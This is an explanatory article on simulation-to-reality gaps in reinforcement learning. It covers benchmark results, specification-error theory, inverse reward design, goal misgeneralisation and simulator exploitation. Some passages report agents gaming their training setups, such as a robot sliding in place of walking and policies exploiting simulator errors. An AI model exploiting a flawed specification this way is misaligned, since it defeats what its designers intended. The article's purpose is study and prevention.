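# Simulation-to-reality gaps as a specification risk: how training environments that differ from deployment cause failures

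## Training in a simulator and what can differ in deployment

Engineers often train an AI agent in a simulator, a program that imitates the setting where the agent will work, and then move it to the real setting, where it often does worse. Roboticists call the difference between the two settings the simulation-to-reality gap and have long treated it as an engineering problem to measure and reduce. Some AI safety researchers argue that because an agent learns to do well in whatever world its designers build for it, a training world that differs from the real one is a wrong instruction, just as a badly chosen scoring rule is. Others answer that the instruction was fine and the agent lacked robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change.

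### Why agents learn in simulators

A robot arm in a warehouse might have to pick objects out of a bin and drop each one into the right box. In reinforcement learning, the arm tries something, receives a numerical score for the result and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. The problem is that this takes many tries. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint Google and UC Berkeley project that taught grasping on real hardware and needed seven robots and 580,000 grasps to reach a success rate of 96 per cent.

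A simulator can run faster than real time. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same game-playing agent twice, ten million steps took 0.3 days in simulation and 19.1 days on physical equipment. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that the team behind the humanoid-robot model GR00T N1 generated 780,000 simulated robot trajectories in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstration.

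Training on real equipment can also cause damage. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an agent learning on a live power grid has no information about how long real circuit breakers take to open and close. It may switch several in quick succession, cause a short circuit and start a fire or black out the system. In a simulator, engineers can stage a slipping grasp a thousand times, and a fall breaks no hardware. They can also restart from exactly the same state and change one thing, such as the friction of a surface, which is impossible with a physical bin.

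### The decision problem in symbols

Researchers describe the arm's task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model with five parts. The states are all the possible situations, including where each object lies, how heavy and slippery it is, and the positions of the arm's joints. The actions are the commands the arm can issue. The transition function gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. For example, a gripper closing on a wet bottle might hold it with probability 0.8 and let it slip with probability 0.2. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, such as 1 when an object lands in the right box and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

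A policy, written π, is the rule the agent has learned for choosing actions from what it observes. One run of the task is an episode, and the return is the total discounted reward that a policy collects in it:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, an object boxed at step 50 adds about 0.61 to the return and one boxed at step 100 adds about 0.37, so boxing objects sooner gives a higher return. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π).

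A real arm never has access to the full state. Its camera shows the top of the heap but not how much each box weighs. The partially observed version of the model therefore adds a set of possible observations and a sensor function that links states to them. The policy has to act on a belief about the state, built from past observations and actions. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) notes that in practice engineers often use a compact summary of the raw sensor data instead.

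### Defining the gap

Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the simulation-to-reality gap of a policy as its score in simulation minus its score in reality:

G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π)

Here ψ can be any measure of performance, as long as the tester applies it the same way in the simulator and in deployment. If the arm boxes 95 of 100 objects in the simulator and 70 of 100 in the warehouse, its gap is 25 percentage points.

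This gap is the difference between a policy's scores in simulation and in the real world, which Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish from the difference between the two environments. A simulator can be wrong in many respects without lowering a given policy's score, and a robust policy can transfer well from a crude simulator. A small gap also doesn't imply a good policy, since a robot arm that fails half the time in both environments has a gap of zero. For this reason, some theorists use a different measure. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) compares the policy's real-world score with that of the best policy for the real world, and the arm would fall far short on that measure.

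G(π) can also be negative. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) examines how faithfully a simulator reproduces real tests. In that paper, one robot scored 0.90 at sorting fruit in simulation and 1.00 in reality. The same robot scored 0.45 at placing objects into boxes in simulation and 0.40 in reality. Large gaps are common, but careful modelling can nearly eliminate them for particular tasks.

### Four places where the worlds differ

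Da and colleagues sort the causes of the gap by the part of the decision process they affect: observations, actions, transitions or reward. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same four categories to agents built on language models.

A simulated depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view, typically returns a clean value for every pixel, whereas a real one leaves holes at the edges of objects and on shiny surfaces, and its errors vary with range and material. *DiffuDepGrasp* (2025) reports that grasping policies trained on perfect depth images, or on images with random noise added, performed reasonably in simulation but had a success rate of zero on the real robot. A stronger method fell from 91.3 per cent in simulation to 46.3 per cent on the real robot. When the researchers added a learned model of depth noise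 to the training, real-world success on familiar objects reached 97.5 per cent. Random noise was not enough because real sensor errors have a structure that it lacks.

A simulated arm may also carry out commands differently from a real one. Most simulated motors respond instantly, but real motors lag, gears have slack, and the manufacturer's firmware may filter a command before the motor receives it. *SimRetract* (2026) describes a robot that takes over a retractor, the instrument that holds a surgical wound open, from a surgeon's hand. The complete system grasped the instrument in 94 per cent of simulated trials and 90 per cent of real ones. When the researchers removed the component that smooths the arm's motion, grasping success dropped by 8 percentage points in simulation and by 36 on the robot. Testing only in simulation would therefore have made smoothing seem much less important than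 it was. A natural explanation is that the simulated arm could carry out abrupt commands and the real one could not, although the experiment does not separate the role of the motors from other effects of jerky movement.

Transitions differ when the same action in the same state leads to a different next state in deployment than in simulation. The robot in *ARMFUL* (2026) lifts large objects by wrapping its whole arm around them. It succeeded in 70 of 100 real attempts and in 76 when the same placements were rerun in simulation. Although the totals were close, some objects behaved differently. Two heavy objects with smooth surfaces slipped out of the real arm more often than in simulation, and others bent or shifted in ways that the simulator could not represent, because it treats every object as perfectly rigid.

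The reward is the easiest of the four to overlook. In a simulator, it can depend on facts that no sensor in the warehouse supplies, such as the exact force of every collision, and the test for success is whatever a programmer found convenient to check. *Physical AI* describes a simulator that rewards a robot for pushing a part to the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. In the warehouse, a rule that counts an object as boxed once its centre lies within the box's outline would give full reward even if the robot had crushed the carton. A policy trained on such a rule can have a gap of zero on the programmer's measure and still fail the customer, so the choice of ψ matters as much as the difference calculated from it.

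Small differences under any of these headings can grow over an episode. Suppose a policy imitates an expert and errs with probability ε = 0.001 per step in the situations the expert would meet. Over T = 100 such steps, it would make 0.1 errors on average. But a single error can put the arm in a position that no demonstration covered, where another error is more likely. *Physical AI* cites a worst-case bound for this effect: if the loss per step is at most 1, the extra loss over the episode can grow in proportion to T²ε (10 in this example) rather than Tε (0.1).

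### A measured example

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) measures the gap on tasks similar to warehouse picking. The robot is a low-cost 3D-printed arm, and the simulator is a digital twin, a virtual copy of one particular physical set-up. Depending on the task, the arm must put objects into a plastic bin, place an object beside or between others, or move an object in a given direction. Hickok tested five policies. Four are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They learned by imitating 3,629 demonstrations that people gave by steering the simulated arm. The definition of the gap is the same for this kind of learning as for trial-and-error learning. The fifth policy is an agent in which a language model writes control code and uses one of the four networks, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

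None of the five had trained on real data from the set-up. Hickok ran each one, unaltered, on the same 45 arrangements of objects in the simulator and on a real table.

| Policy (model name) | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real arm | G(π), percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol agent with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 13 |
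| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 9 |

All five policies did worse in reality than in simulation, but their ranking was the same. The simulator was therefore a fair way to compare policies, though it predicted their actual performance poorly. The individual figures are imprecise because the tests covered only 45 arrangements in a single room, but the direction of the gap is consistent. Of the 67 episodes whose outcomes differed, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real arm.

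GR00T N1.7 put a single object into the bin in all nine simulated episodes but only three of nine real ones. Hickok attributes the low real scores on the bin tasks largely to the real bin, which is far lighter than the simulated one and so easier to knock out of place. An episode fails if the bin moves more than half an inch, so the simulated bin's excess mass had made a clumsy approach look harmless.

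The gap was far larger for an agent that Zhou and colleagues trained to play Breakout, an Atari bat-and-ball game, as a stand-in for controlling connected devices. On their scale, random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. After training with a standard algorithm, the agent scored 11.6 in simulation but 0.02 on the physical set-up, where it watched a screen through a camera and pressed keys through an emulated keyboard. When the camera image was the only change from the simulation, it scored 0.006, so the difference in observations was enough to cause the failure, although the slight blur and dimmer colours would not have troubled a person. An agent trained with the same algorithm on the physical equipment scored 0.49.

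However, that last agent's score fell from 0.49 to 0.02 when the researchers shifted its view of the screen by five pixels. It was brittle even though it had trained in the real world, which gives some support to the view that the problem is one of robustness.

### Fidelity and coverage

Hickok's overweight bin is a failure of fidelity, meaning that the simulator got something wrong about the real situation. Sometimes the simulator lacks a whole mechanism, and adjusting its existing settings can't help. *Physical AI* gives the examples of cables twisting and a soft gripper pad yielding. In a failure of coverage, by contrast, the simulator could produce the real situation but almost never does.

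Most simulators have free parameters, such as masses, friction values, lighting and the number of objects. Fixing all of them gives a level, which is one concrete environment, such as an 80-gram bin with a certain friction and twelve objects in stated positions under one lamp. The parameter space is the set of all levels the simulator can produce. The fault is called a fidelity fault if the real warehouse matches no level in that space, and a coverage fault if it matches one that training rarely visits. Theorists sometimes assume there is no fidelity fault. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* does so explicitly, with a "realizability" assumption that the real environment belongs to the set of simulated ones.

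Domain randomisation is the usual way to widen coverage. The agent trains on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution, often a uniform one, that does not depend on what the agent can already do. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, distinguish a visual form, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from a dynamics form, which varies masses, friction and contact forces. A curriculum instead changes the sequence of training levels as the agent learns. For example, it might widen the range of bin masses each time the arm can handle the current range.

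Random draws can leave coverage thin even when the range is generous. Suppose that the simulator picks the bin's mass uniformly between 50 grams and 5 kilograms, while the real bin weighs less than 100 grams. About one level in a hundred has such a bin. If the warehouse also has glossy packaging and tightly wedged objects, each of which turns up independently in a tenth of levels, the combination appears once in ten thousand. Domain randomisation maximises the average return over the distribution, so a policy that fails on every one of those levels gives up at most 0.01 per cent of its average success rate, and training has next to no reason to correct it. (Random levels also tend to be too easy to teach the agent much.)

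Training on varied simulations can work better than training on a single accurate one. *Physical AI* reports an experiment that compared a faithful copy of a real scene with a family of looser variants, which kept the objects' positions and the ways a robot could grasp or open them. Policies trained on the variants succeeded 90 per cent of the time in the original real scene, compared with 25 per cent for policies trained on the faithful copy. Variety does not make up for a simulator that lacks the relevant physics, however. If a bin is too heavy to nudge in every variant, the arm will not learn to avoid nudging it.

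Whether a problem counts as one fault or the other depends on how the simulator is designed. If the bin's mass is a constant in the code, a wrong value is an error of fidelity. Once an engineer makes the mass a parameter with a range wide enough to include the real value, the remaining risk is that training rarely samples masses near it. Someone has to decide which quantities to vary, over what range, and how often each value should occur.

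## Why the training environment counts as part of the specification

The choice of which quantities a simulator varies, and how often each value occurs, influences which policy training produces. The choice of reward function does too, and people readily call a badly chosen reward a specification mistake. Dennis (2023), in the Berkeley doctoral thesis *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, describes a badly chosen simulator the same way, since the reward and the simulator are both parts of a message from the designer of an AI system to the algorithm that trains it.

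### A simulator as a message

Dennis splits the use of AI on a real problem into two steps. The designer first writes down an explicit problem, such as a dataset with a scoring rule, a Markov decision process or a simulator. An optimiser, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, then searches for a solution to exactly that problem. Most AI research concerns the search. Dennis argues that computation is now so cheap, and algorithms so good, that writing down the right problem is often the harder step. The thesis therefore assumes that the optimiser can solve any problem it is given.

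Dennis compares a written problem, which leaves most things out, to a JPEG file. Compressing a photograph discards fine detail that people barely notice, and the program that opens the file fills the gaps with something that looks much the same. A simulator of a warehouse likewise omits almost everything about the real one, which is harmless if training fills the gaps in a way that leads to equally good behaviour. But designers of simulators rarely know which omissions are harmless, whereas the inventors of JPEG knew which details the human eye would miss.

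*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) counts the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. In one of its examples, a simulated robot that was meant to walk learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. The paper attributes this to false assumptions about the simulator's physics, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) includes the training algorithm in the specification as well. It mentions an agent that practises conversation with simulated people, whose quirks real people don't share.

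### Specification error and its two parts

Dennis calls the designer's task a specification design problem. The designer picks a specification P from an available set, and a fixed solution method turns it into a policy π_P, which acts in the real world. That world has features θ, such as how people pack the bins, which follow a true distribution. The designer knows this distribution, but the optimiser has no access to it. A utility function U(π, θ) measures how much the designer values running policy π when the features are θ. The designer aims to choose the P with the highest average utility E[U(π_P, θ)] over the true distribution.

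Nothing in this aim requires P to be accurate, only that it lead to a good policy. Dennis measures the designer's failure by the specification error, the value lost by having written down the wrong problem:

SE(P) = E[U(π*, θ)] − E[U(π_P, θ)]

Here π* is the best policy for the true distribution. The formula does not include the policy's score in the simulator, so specification error is a different quantity from the simulation-to-reality gap.

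To split the error, Dennis treats a specification as a list of claims about the world, for example that the bin weighs two kilograms. Imagine that someone corrects every false claim on the list but adds no new ones. Training on this corrected specification gives a policy π_c, and the error falls into two parts:

misspecification error = E[U(π_c, θ)] − E[U(π_P, θ)]

underspecification error = E[U(π*, θ)] − E[U(π_c, θ)]

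The π_c terms cancel in the sum, leaving SE(P). Underspecification error is never negative, because no policy outperforms π*. Misspecification error can be negative if a false claim happens to compensate for an omission. For example, a simulator that omits wet packaging but makes every surface slightly too slippery may produce a firmer grip than one with the correct friction for dry goods.

Dennis illustrates both parts with a car whose brakes fail on a hill above a cliff. The car is moving slowly but gaining speed, and the driver can stop it only by steering into a wall after 200 metres or another after 800 metres. The description omits the car's speed, its safety equipment and the injuries each crash would cause. The driver should still take the nearer wall, because the car would hit the farther one faster and either wall is better than the cliff. The omissions don't change the decision,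 so they cause no underspecification error. For the same reason, a wrong figure for the speed would cause no misspecification error. But a false belief that the car will roll to a stop before the cliff could kill the driver.

It is optimistic to assume that the designer knows the true distribution. Someone building a warehouse simulator may have no data on how people pack the bins, and so can't calculate the specification error in advance. The definition is more useful for working out which kinds of mistake do the most damage.

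### Loose bins and stacked bins

Suppose 80 per cent of the bins in a warehouse hold loose objects and 20 per cent hold stacked objects. Training can produce either of two policies. Policy A always succeeds on loose bins and always fails on stacked ones, while policy B succeeds 90 per cent of the time on both. In the real warehouse, A scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and B scores 0.9, so B is better. But training selects whichever policy scores higher in the simulator.

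| Bins in the simulator | Simulated score of A | Simulated score of B | Policy selected | Real score | Specification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All loose | 1.00 | 0.90 | A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 5% stacked | 0.95 | 0.90 | A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 20% stacked (the true mix) | 0.80 | 0.90 | B | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mix left open, filled in as 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | B | 0.9 | 0 |

The designer whose simulator has only loose bins has in effect claimed that no bins are stacked. Correcting the stacked share to 20 per cent would change the choice from A to B, so the whole loss of 0.1 is misspecification error. (A's simulation-to-reality gap is larger, at 0.2.) A designer who leaves the mix unspecified makes no claim about it. If the optimiser then uses equal shares, it selects B and the designer loses nothing, even though the real mix is far from 50/50.

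The size of a simulator's error matters less than whether it changes the choice of policy. When a share q of the bins is stacked, A scores 1 − q, so B does better whenever q is above 0.1. A simulator with 50 per cent stacked bins is wrong by 30 percentage points but still favours B, so the error does not reduce the deployment score. One with 5 per cent is wrong by only 15 points but favours A, which scores 0.1 lower than B in deployment. Dennis makes a similar point by plotting each policy's performance in one possible world against its performance in another. If some policy does nearly as well as possible in both, as B does here, small errors in the specification are usually harmless. If every gain in one world brings an equal loss in the other, a small error can lead to the choice of a policy that does badly.

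The bin example also supports treating reward and environment alike. Suppose the simulator has the correct 20 per cent of stacked bins, but a bug in the reward code gives no credit for objects taken from them. A now scores 0.8 in training and B scores 0.72. These are the scores from the all-loose simulator multiplied by 0.8, so training favours A in the same proportion. Most people would call the bug a specification error. Leaving stacked bins out of the simulator misleads training in the same way, so it arguably counts as a specification error too.

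### Why more detail can make things worse

Specifying something can be worse than leaving it to the optimiser's default, because the designer may get it wrong. Suppose an engineer estimates the share of loose bins from a small sample, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The true share is 80 per cent, and any estimate above 90 per cent leads training to select A. This happens about one time in six, for an average loss of 0.016. If the engineer leaves the share unspecified, the 50/50 default causes no loss.

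Dennis finds the same pattern in a larger calculation with many independent guessing games, each with two possible states. A correct guess earns a payoff C, a wrong guess earns 0, and abstaining earns a smaller, certain payoff I. For each game, the designer can state how likely each state is, but random noise corrupts the statement. The optimiser treats the states of any unmentioned game as equally likely. A sensible designer starts with the games where a correct guess pays far more than abstaining and one state is very likely. Statements about these games help a lot, and moderate noise does not change the best choice. In the remaining games, the two states are almost equally likely and abstaining pays almost as much as a correct guess. Statements about them bring little benefit and can easily turn a sound default into a bad guess. Past some point, each further statement increases total error.

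The value of a statement also depends on what the designer has already said. Dennis defines this value as the designer's utility with the statement minus the utility without it. In a test that awards 10 points for getting at least one of two true-or-false questions right, someone who guesses both answers scores 7.5 points on average. Learning one answer guarantees the full 10 points, a gain of 2.5, so learning the other adds nothing. In the bin example, stating the true mix adds nothing to the designer's utility if the optimiser assumes equal shares, but adds 0.1 if it assumes every bin is loose.

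These results don't show that vague simulators are safe. If only 5 per cent of the real bins were stacked, A would score 0.95 in the warehouse, and training on the 50/50 default would select B, which would score 0.05 less. Equal shares aren't neutral either, because their effect depends on how the simulator divides the cases. If it distinguishes twenty arrangements of objects, nineteen loose and one stacked, a uniform draw over arrangements makes 5 per cent of the bins stacked, and training selects A again. Dennis doesn't address how an optimiser ought to fill in what the designer omits, and takes the method as given. In practice, domain randomisation often fills the gaps with uniform draws, and some curricula fill them with levels on which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return.

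### Inverse reward design

The idea that an instruction depends on its setting appears earlier in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). The paper argues that a reward function is only evidence of what its designer wants, and that this evidence holds for the environments the designer had in mind. It compares this to ordinary speech, where someone who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. An agent can interpret a reward similarly if it knows the circumstances in which the designer wrote it.

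In one example, an engineer, Alice, designs a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects only dirt paths and grass, and her reward favours dirt. The robot then comes across lava, which Alice never thought about. If it follows the written reward literally, it may drive through the lava, because the reward doesn't penalise it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reverse the design process with Bayes' rule. They assume that Alice is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in the training environment is good by her true standard. If r̂ is the written reward, r* the true one and M the training environment, then

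P(r̂ | r*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[r*(ξ)])

where ξ is the path that a robot following r̂ takes through M, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot combines this with its prior beliefs about r* to work out which true rewards are plausible. Because M contains no lava, a true reward that punishes lava heavily and one that ignores it explain Alice's choice equally well. The written reward is therefore informative about grass but says nothing reliable about lava.

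The robot still has to plan under this uncertainty. If the plausible rewards for a lava square range from −10 to +10 and average 0, a robot that plans by the average will drive across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make it plan for the worst plausible reward, so it goes around.

Inverse Reward Design tested its method on grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps also contained 5 per cent lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when each type of terrain had its own label. In a harder version, lava had no label and the robot received 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on those labels. The robot looks for a reward that is a weighted sum of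 the 50 numbers, but the labels cannot be calculated that way, so it was harder for the robot to find a reward that matched the intended behaviour and to judge how uncertain to be about it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot using this method will avoid everything unfamiliar, including an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases. The method also assumes simple reward functions and requires the robot to solve a planning problem many times, which is difficult in complex environments.

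Dennis describes specification design problems as a generalisation of this work in which the designer has to specify the environment as well as the reward. Under inverse reward design, an agent treats the training environment as an accurate record of what the designer had in mind and is uncertain about the reward outside it. In Dennis's framework, the environment itself can contain false information. An arm that kept a record of having trained only on loose bins could at least recognise that its instructions did not cover a stacked bin, whereas policy A would try to pick from it and fail.

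### The case for calling it a robustness failure

Other researchers would classify many of these failures differently. A 2018 post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, divided technical AI safety problems into specification (what the system should do), robustness (whether it keeps working when conditions change) and assurance (how people monitor and control it). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same division. A warehouse arm that meets unfamiliar bins has the same task under new conditions, so its failure fits most naturally under robustness.

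Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when the specification is correct. Two policies may do equally well on all the training data and differ only in situations that training never covered. Which one emerges depends on chance, such as a neural network's random starting values, and on inductive biases, the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies towards some solutions over others. If two training runs use the same simulator and reward, but only one produces a policy that can handle stacked bins, the specification alone can't explain the difference because it was the same in both runs.

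The specification view may also be too broad. No simulator contains every situation an agent will meet in deployment. If each omission counts as a mistake in the specification, then every failure to generalise is a specification failure and the term no longer distinguishes anything. Kenton and colleagues come close to this position, since they list a change in the situations an agent meets as one form of misspecification. Yet people often cope with incomplete instructions. A worker who has practised only on loose bins can usually manage a stacked one. The Breakout agent that Zhou and colleagues trained on real equipment failed when its view of the screen moved by five pixels, a change few people would think to mention in a specification.

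A related dispute uses the terms outer and inner alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) distinguishes what designers optimise a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if it optimises for anything. Outer alignment means the written objective matches the designer's wishes, and inner alignment means the trained system pursues the written objective. Shah and colleagues treat goal misgeneralisation as a failure of inner alignment. They call the training feedback in such cases underspecified, meaning several goals fit it equally well. Dennis's underspecification error is narrower, because an omission counts only when it leaves the designer worse off.

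The online essay *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argues the opposite, that if the training algorithm optimises successfully, any failure to carry over from training to deployment is an outer alignment failure. Much of this disagreement depends on whether "the objective" means the reward function alone or the reward function together with the training environments. The second reading is closer to what the algorithm does, because the algorithm maximises average return over training levels, and the reward for a situation that never occurs in training has no effect on the policy.

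Defenders of the first reading can reply that a reward function still has a definite value in new situations, and that people can check whether the policy's behaviour scores well there. *Outer vs inner misalignment*, another online essay, points out that this check works when the two environments are similar but becomes ambiguous after a large change, such as a move from simulation to the real world. In the warehouse example, the simulator treats cartons as rigid, so its designer has no reason to say whether a crushed one counts as boxed. Nothing in the training run settles whether the original rule still applies literally, in which case the reward was wrong, or should extend to what the designer meant, in which case the reward was right and the policy failed to follow it.

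### One failure under both descriptions

Both sides can cite an experiment by Shah and colleagues. In a simple grid game, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy any monster that hits the agent. The best policy is to gather shields while monsters are around and apples once the monsters are gone. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. It kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

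On Dennis's account, the designer made a false claim about how long episodes last. Correcting it to 200 steps removes the failure without changing the reward or the learning algorithm, so the loss is misspecification error. *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests classifying failures by how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent them. The same standard, applied to the environment instead of the rewards, would support Dennis's account, since longer episodes were enough to prevent the failure.

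Shah and colleagues can answer that the short episodes did not reward the wrong behaviour. The agent earned points for apples and never for shields, so the information it needed was available. The intended policy would also have done well in 25 steps, but the algorithm learned a different policy that did about as well.

In the all-loose bin simulator, policy A beats B by 1.0 to 0.9, so a better optimiser would only select A more reliably. In the monster game, by contrast, a learner with better inductive biases could have found the intended policy without any change to the simulator. This suggests a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. If the intended behaviour scores lower in the simulator than what the agent learned, the specification is at fault. If it scores as well, the specification was compatible with the intended behaviour, but the learning process failed to find it, although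 a more informative environment might still have prevented the mistake. By this test, the monster game is mainly a failure of generalisation, even though changing the specification also fixes it.

The same simulator can produce either kind of failure. Suppose the bin example also includes a policy C that always succeeds on both loose and stacked bins. In the all-loose simulator, C ties with A at 1.0, so inductive biases or chance will determine which one training produces. If it produces A, the failure is partly the designer's fault, because the simulator scored both policies equally, and partly a result of how the algorithm selected between them.

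### What the label changes in practice

Suppose the arm starts work and fails on stacked bins. If the fault is in the specification, the people who built the simulator have to find out how workers really pack the bins and either add stacked ones or leave the mix open. This might take a day of counting before training, but afterwards it also requires a new training run, because more practice in the old simulator would only strengthen the preference for A. Krakovna and colleagues warn that such faults matter more as algorithms improve, since a strong optimiser can find an unintended solution that a weaker one would miss.

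If the fault lies in generalisation, the people who design and test the learning system must do more of the work. Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that all fit the data and deferring to a person when they disagree. The arm would then call a worker whenever the models chose different grasps for an unfamiliar bin. The team would not need to know in advance what the simulator left out, but an arm that acts only when every model agrees may call for help far too often. The proposal resembles inverse reward design, which also keeps several interpretations open and acts cautiously where they differ. Monitoring after deployment can catch failures that both methods miss, though someone then has to work out how to retrain the system.

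The remedies overlap most in training data. Shah and colleagues call the problem one of robustness, but the first fix they propose is to include more varied situations, which changes the environment. They add that it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment. A team that relies only on this fix has to foresee the missing situation, which the designer failed to do in the first place.

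Engineers can waste a lot of effort improving a learning algorithm when the fault is in the simulator. One easy check is to script the intended behaviour, or have a person steer the arm through it, and score the result in the simulator. If an arm learned by trial and error in Hickok's simulator, where the bin was too heavy to move easily, a careful approach and a clumsy one would both get the object into the bin. The clumsy one would be quicker and so earn a higher return, even though it would knock the real bin out of place. The engineers would have to correct the bin's mass, because no improvement to the learning algorithm would fix the problem.

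## How training exploits a simulator's errors

Hickok's overweight bin favours clumsy policies, but even errors that favour no particular behaviour can mislead training. A learning algorithm compares many policies and keeps those with the highest simulated scores, and these tend to be the ones whose performance the simulator overestimates.

### Why the winner looks too good

Suppose 100 policies are equally good in the real warehouse, and the simulator's score for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average simulated score is about right, but the largest of the 100 errors is about 2.5 on average, so the highest-scoring policy looks about 2.5 better than it is. With 10,000 policies, the overestimate is about 3.9.

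The choice does no harm here because the policies are equally good. If their real quality also varies, again with a standard deviation of 1, the winner scores about 3.5 in the simulator. On average, half of that score is real quality and half is error, so the winner's real quality is about 1.8, while that of the best of the 100 policies is 2.5. The simulation-to-reality gap is then about 1.8 and the specification error about 0.7.

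Running more simulated episodes averages out random variation between episodes, but it doesn't correct a wrong friction value, which affects every episode in the same way. A simulator's errors are also rarely independent across policies. An error that raises every policy's score equally doesn't change which policy the algorithm chooses, but one that raises the scores of a family of similar policies, such as those that nudge the bin, is worse because the algorithm can improve its score step by step by moving further into that family.

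Roboticists call a version of this effect the simulation optimisation bias. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a designer who trains on n levels drawn at random from a distribution. Let Ĵₙ(π) be a policy's average return on those n levels and J(π) its expected return over the whole distribution. The bias is

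b = E[max Ĵₙ(π)] − max J(π) ≥ 0

where each maximum is over all policies. It can't be negative. The best score on the sample is at least the score that the truly best policy gets there, and that policy's sample score is right on average. The bias shrinks as n grows. However, the formula assumes that the real world comes from the same distribution as the training levels, so it leaves out any mechanism that every level lacks.

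Muratore and colleagues tested the problem on two real devices, a tilting plate that must keep a ball at its centre and a cart that must balance a pole. Policies trained on a single model with the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real devices they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial.

One warning sign is a weak correlation between simulated and real scores across policies. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes such a measure, in which a value near 1 predicts good transfer and a value near 0 indicates that the agent exploited the simulator. The correlation for Hickok's five policies is about 0.9. But the four networks learned by copying human demonstrations, so their training never searched for behaviour that the simulator scored too highly.

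### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how wrong a policy's simulated value can be when the simulator is slightly wrong at each step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. In each state, take the absolute difference between the simulated and real probability of every possible next state, and add these up. Let ε_T be the largest such total and ε_R the largest error in the expected reward. Then for every policy and starting state

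|V_real − V_sim| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

where V is the policy's expected return. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the rewards are right and ε_T is 0.001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001/(2 × 0.0001) = 4.95, so the simulator can misjudge a policy by about 5 out of 100. (Some authors define the transition error as half the total, which removes the 2 from the formula.)

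If the differences between the simulator's outcome probabilities and the real ones total 0.001, the simulator has shifted a probability of only 0.0005 from some outcomes to others. For example, a robot arm might earn 1 per step while it works and have a 0.0005 chance per step of jamming permanently, which the simulator omits. The real arm has about a 5 per cent chance of having jammed after 100 steps and a 39 per cent chance after 1,000. Its value is 100 in the simulator and 95.3 in reality.

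Lobel and Parr use a similar two-state example, with the roles of the two worlds reversed, to show that their tighter bound can't be improved. The older formula keeps adding error for runs that have already gone wrong, so for large errors it exceeds the highest possible return.

| Total transition error per step | Older bound on the misjudgement | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.495 | 0.493 |
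| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

(The figures assume γ = 0.99, correct rewards and a maximum return of 100.)

A reward error of 0.001 adds at most 0.1 to the bound because it affects only the step where it occurs, whereas a wrong transition can affect every later step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the effect of transition errors grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). If γ were 0.9 instead of 0.99, the same transition error could change a policy's estimated return by at most about 0.45 per cent of the maximum return.

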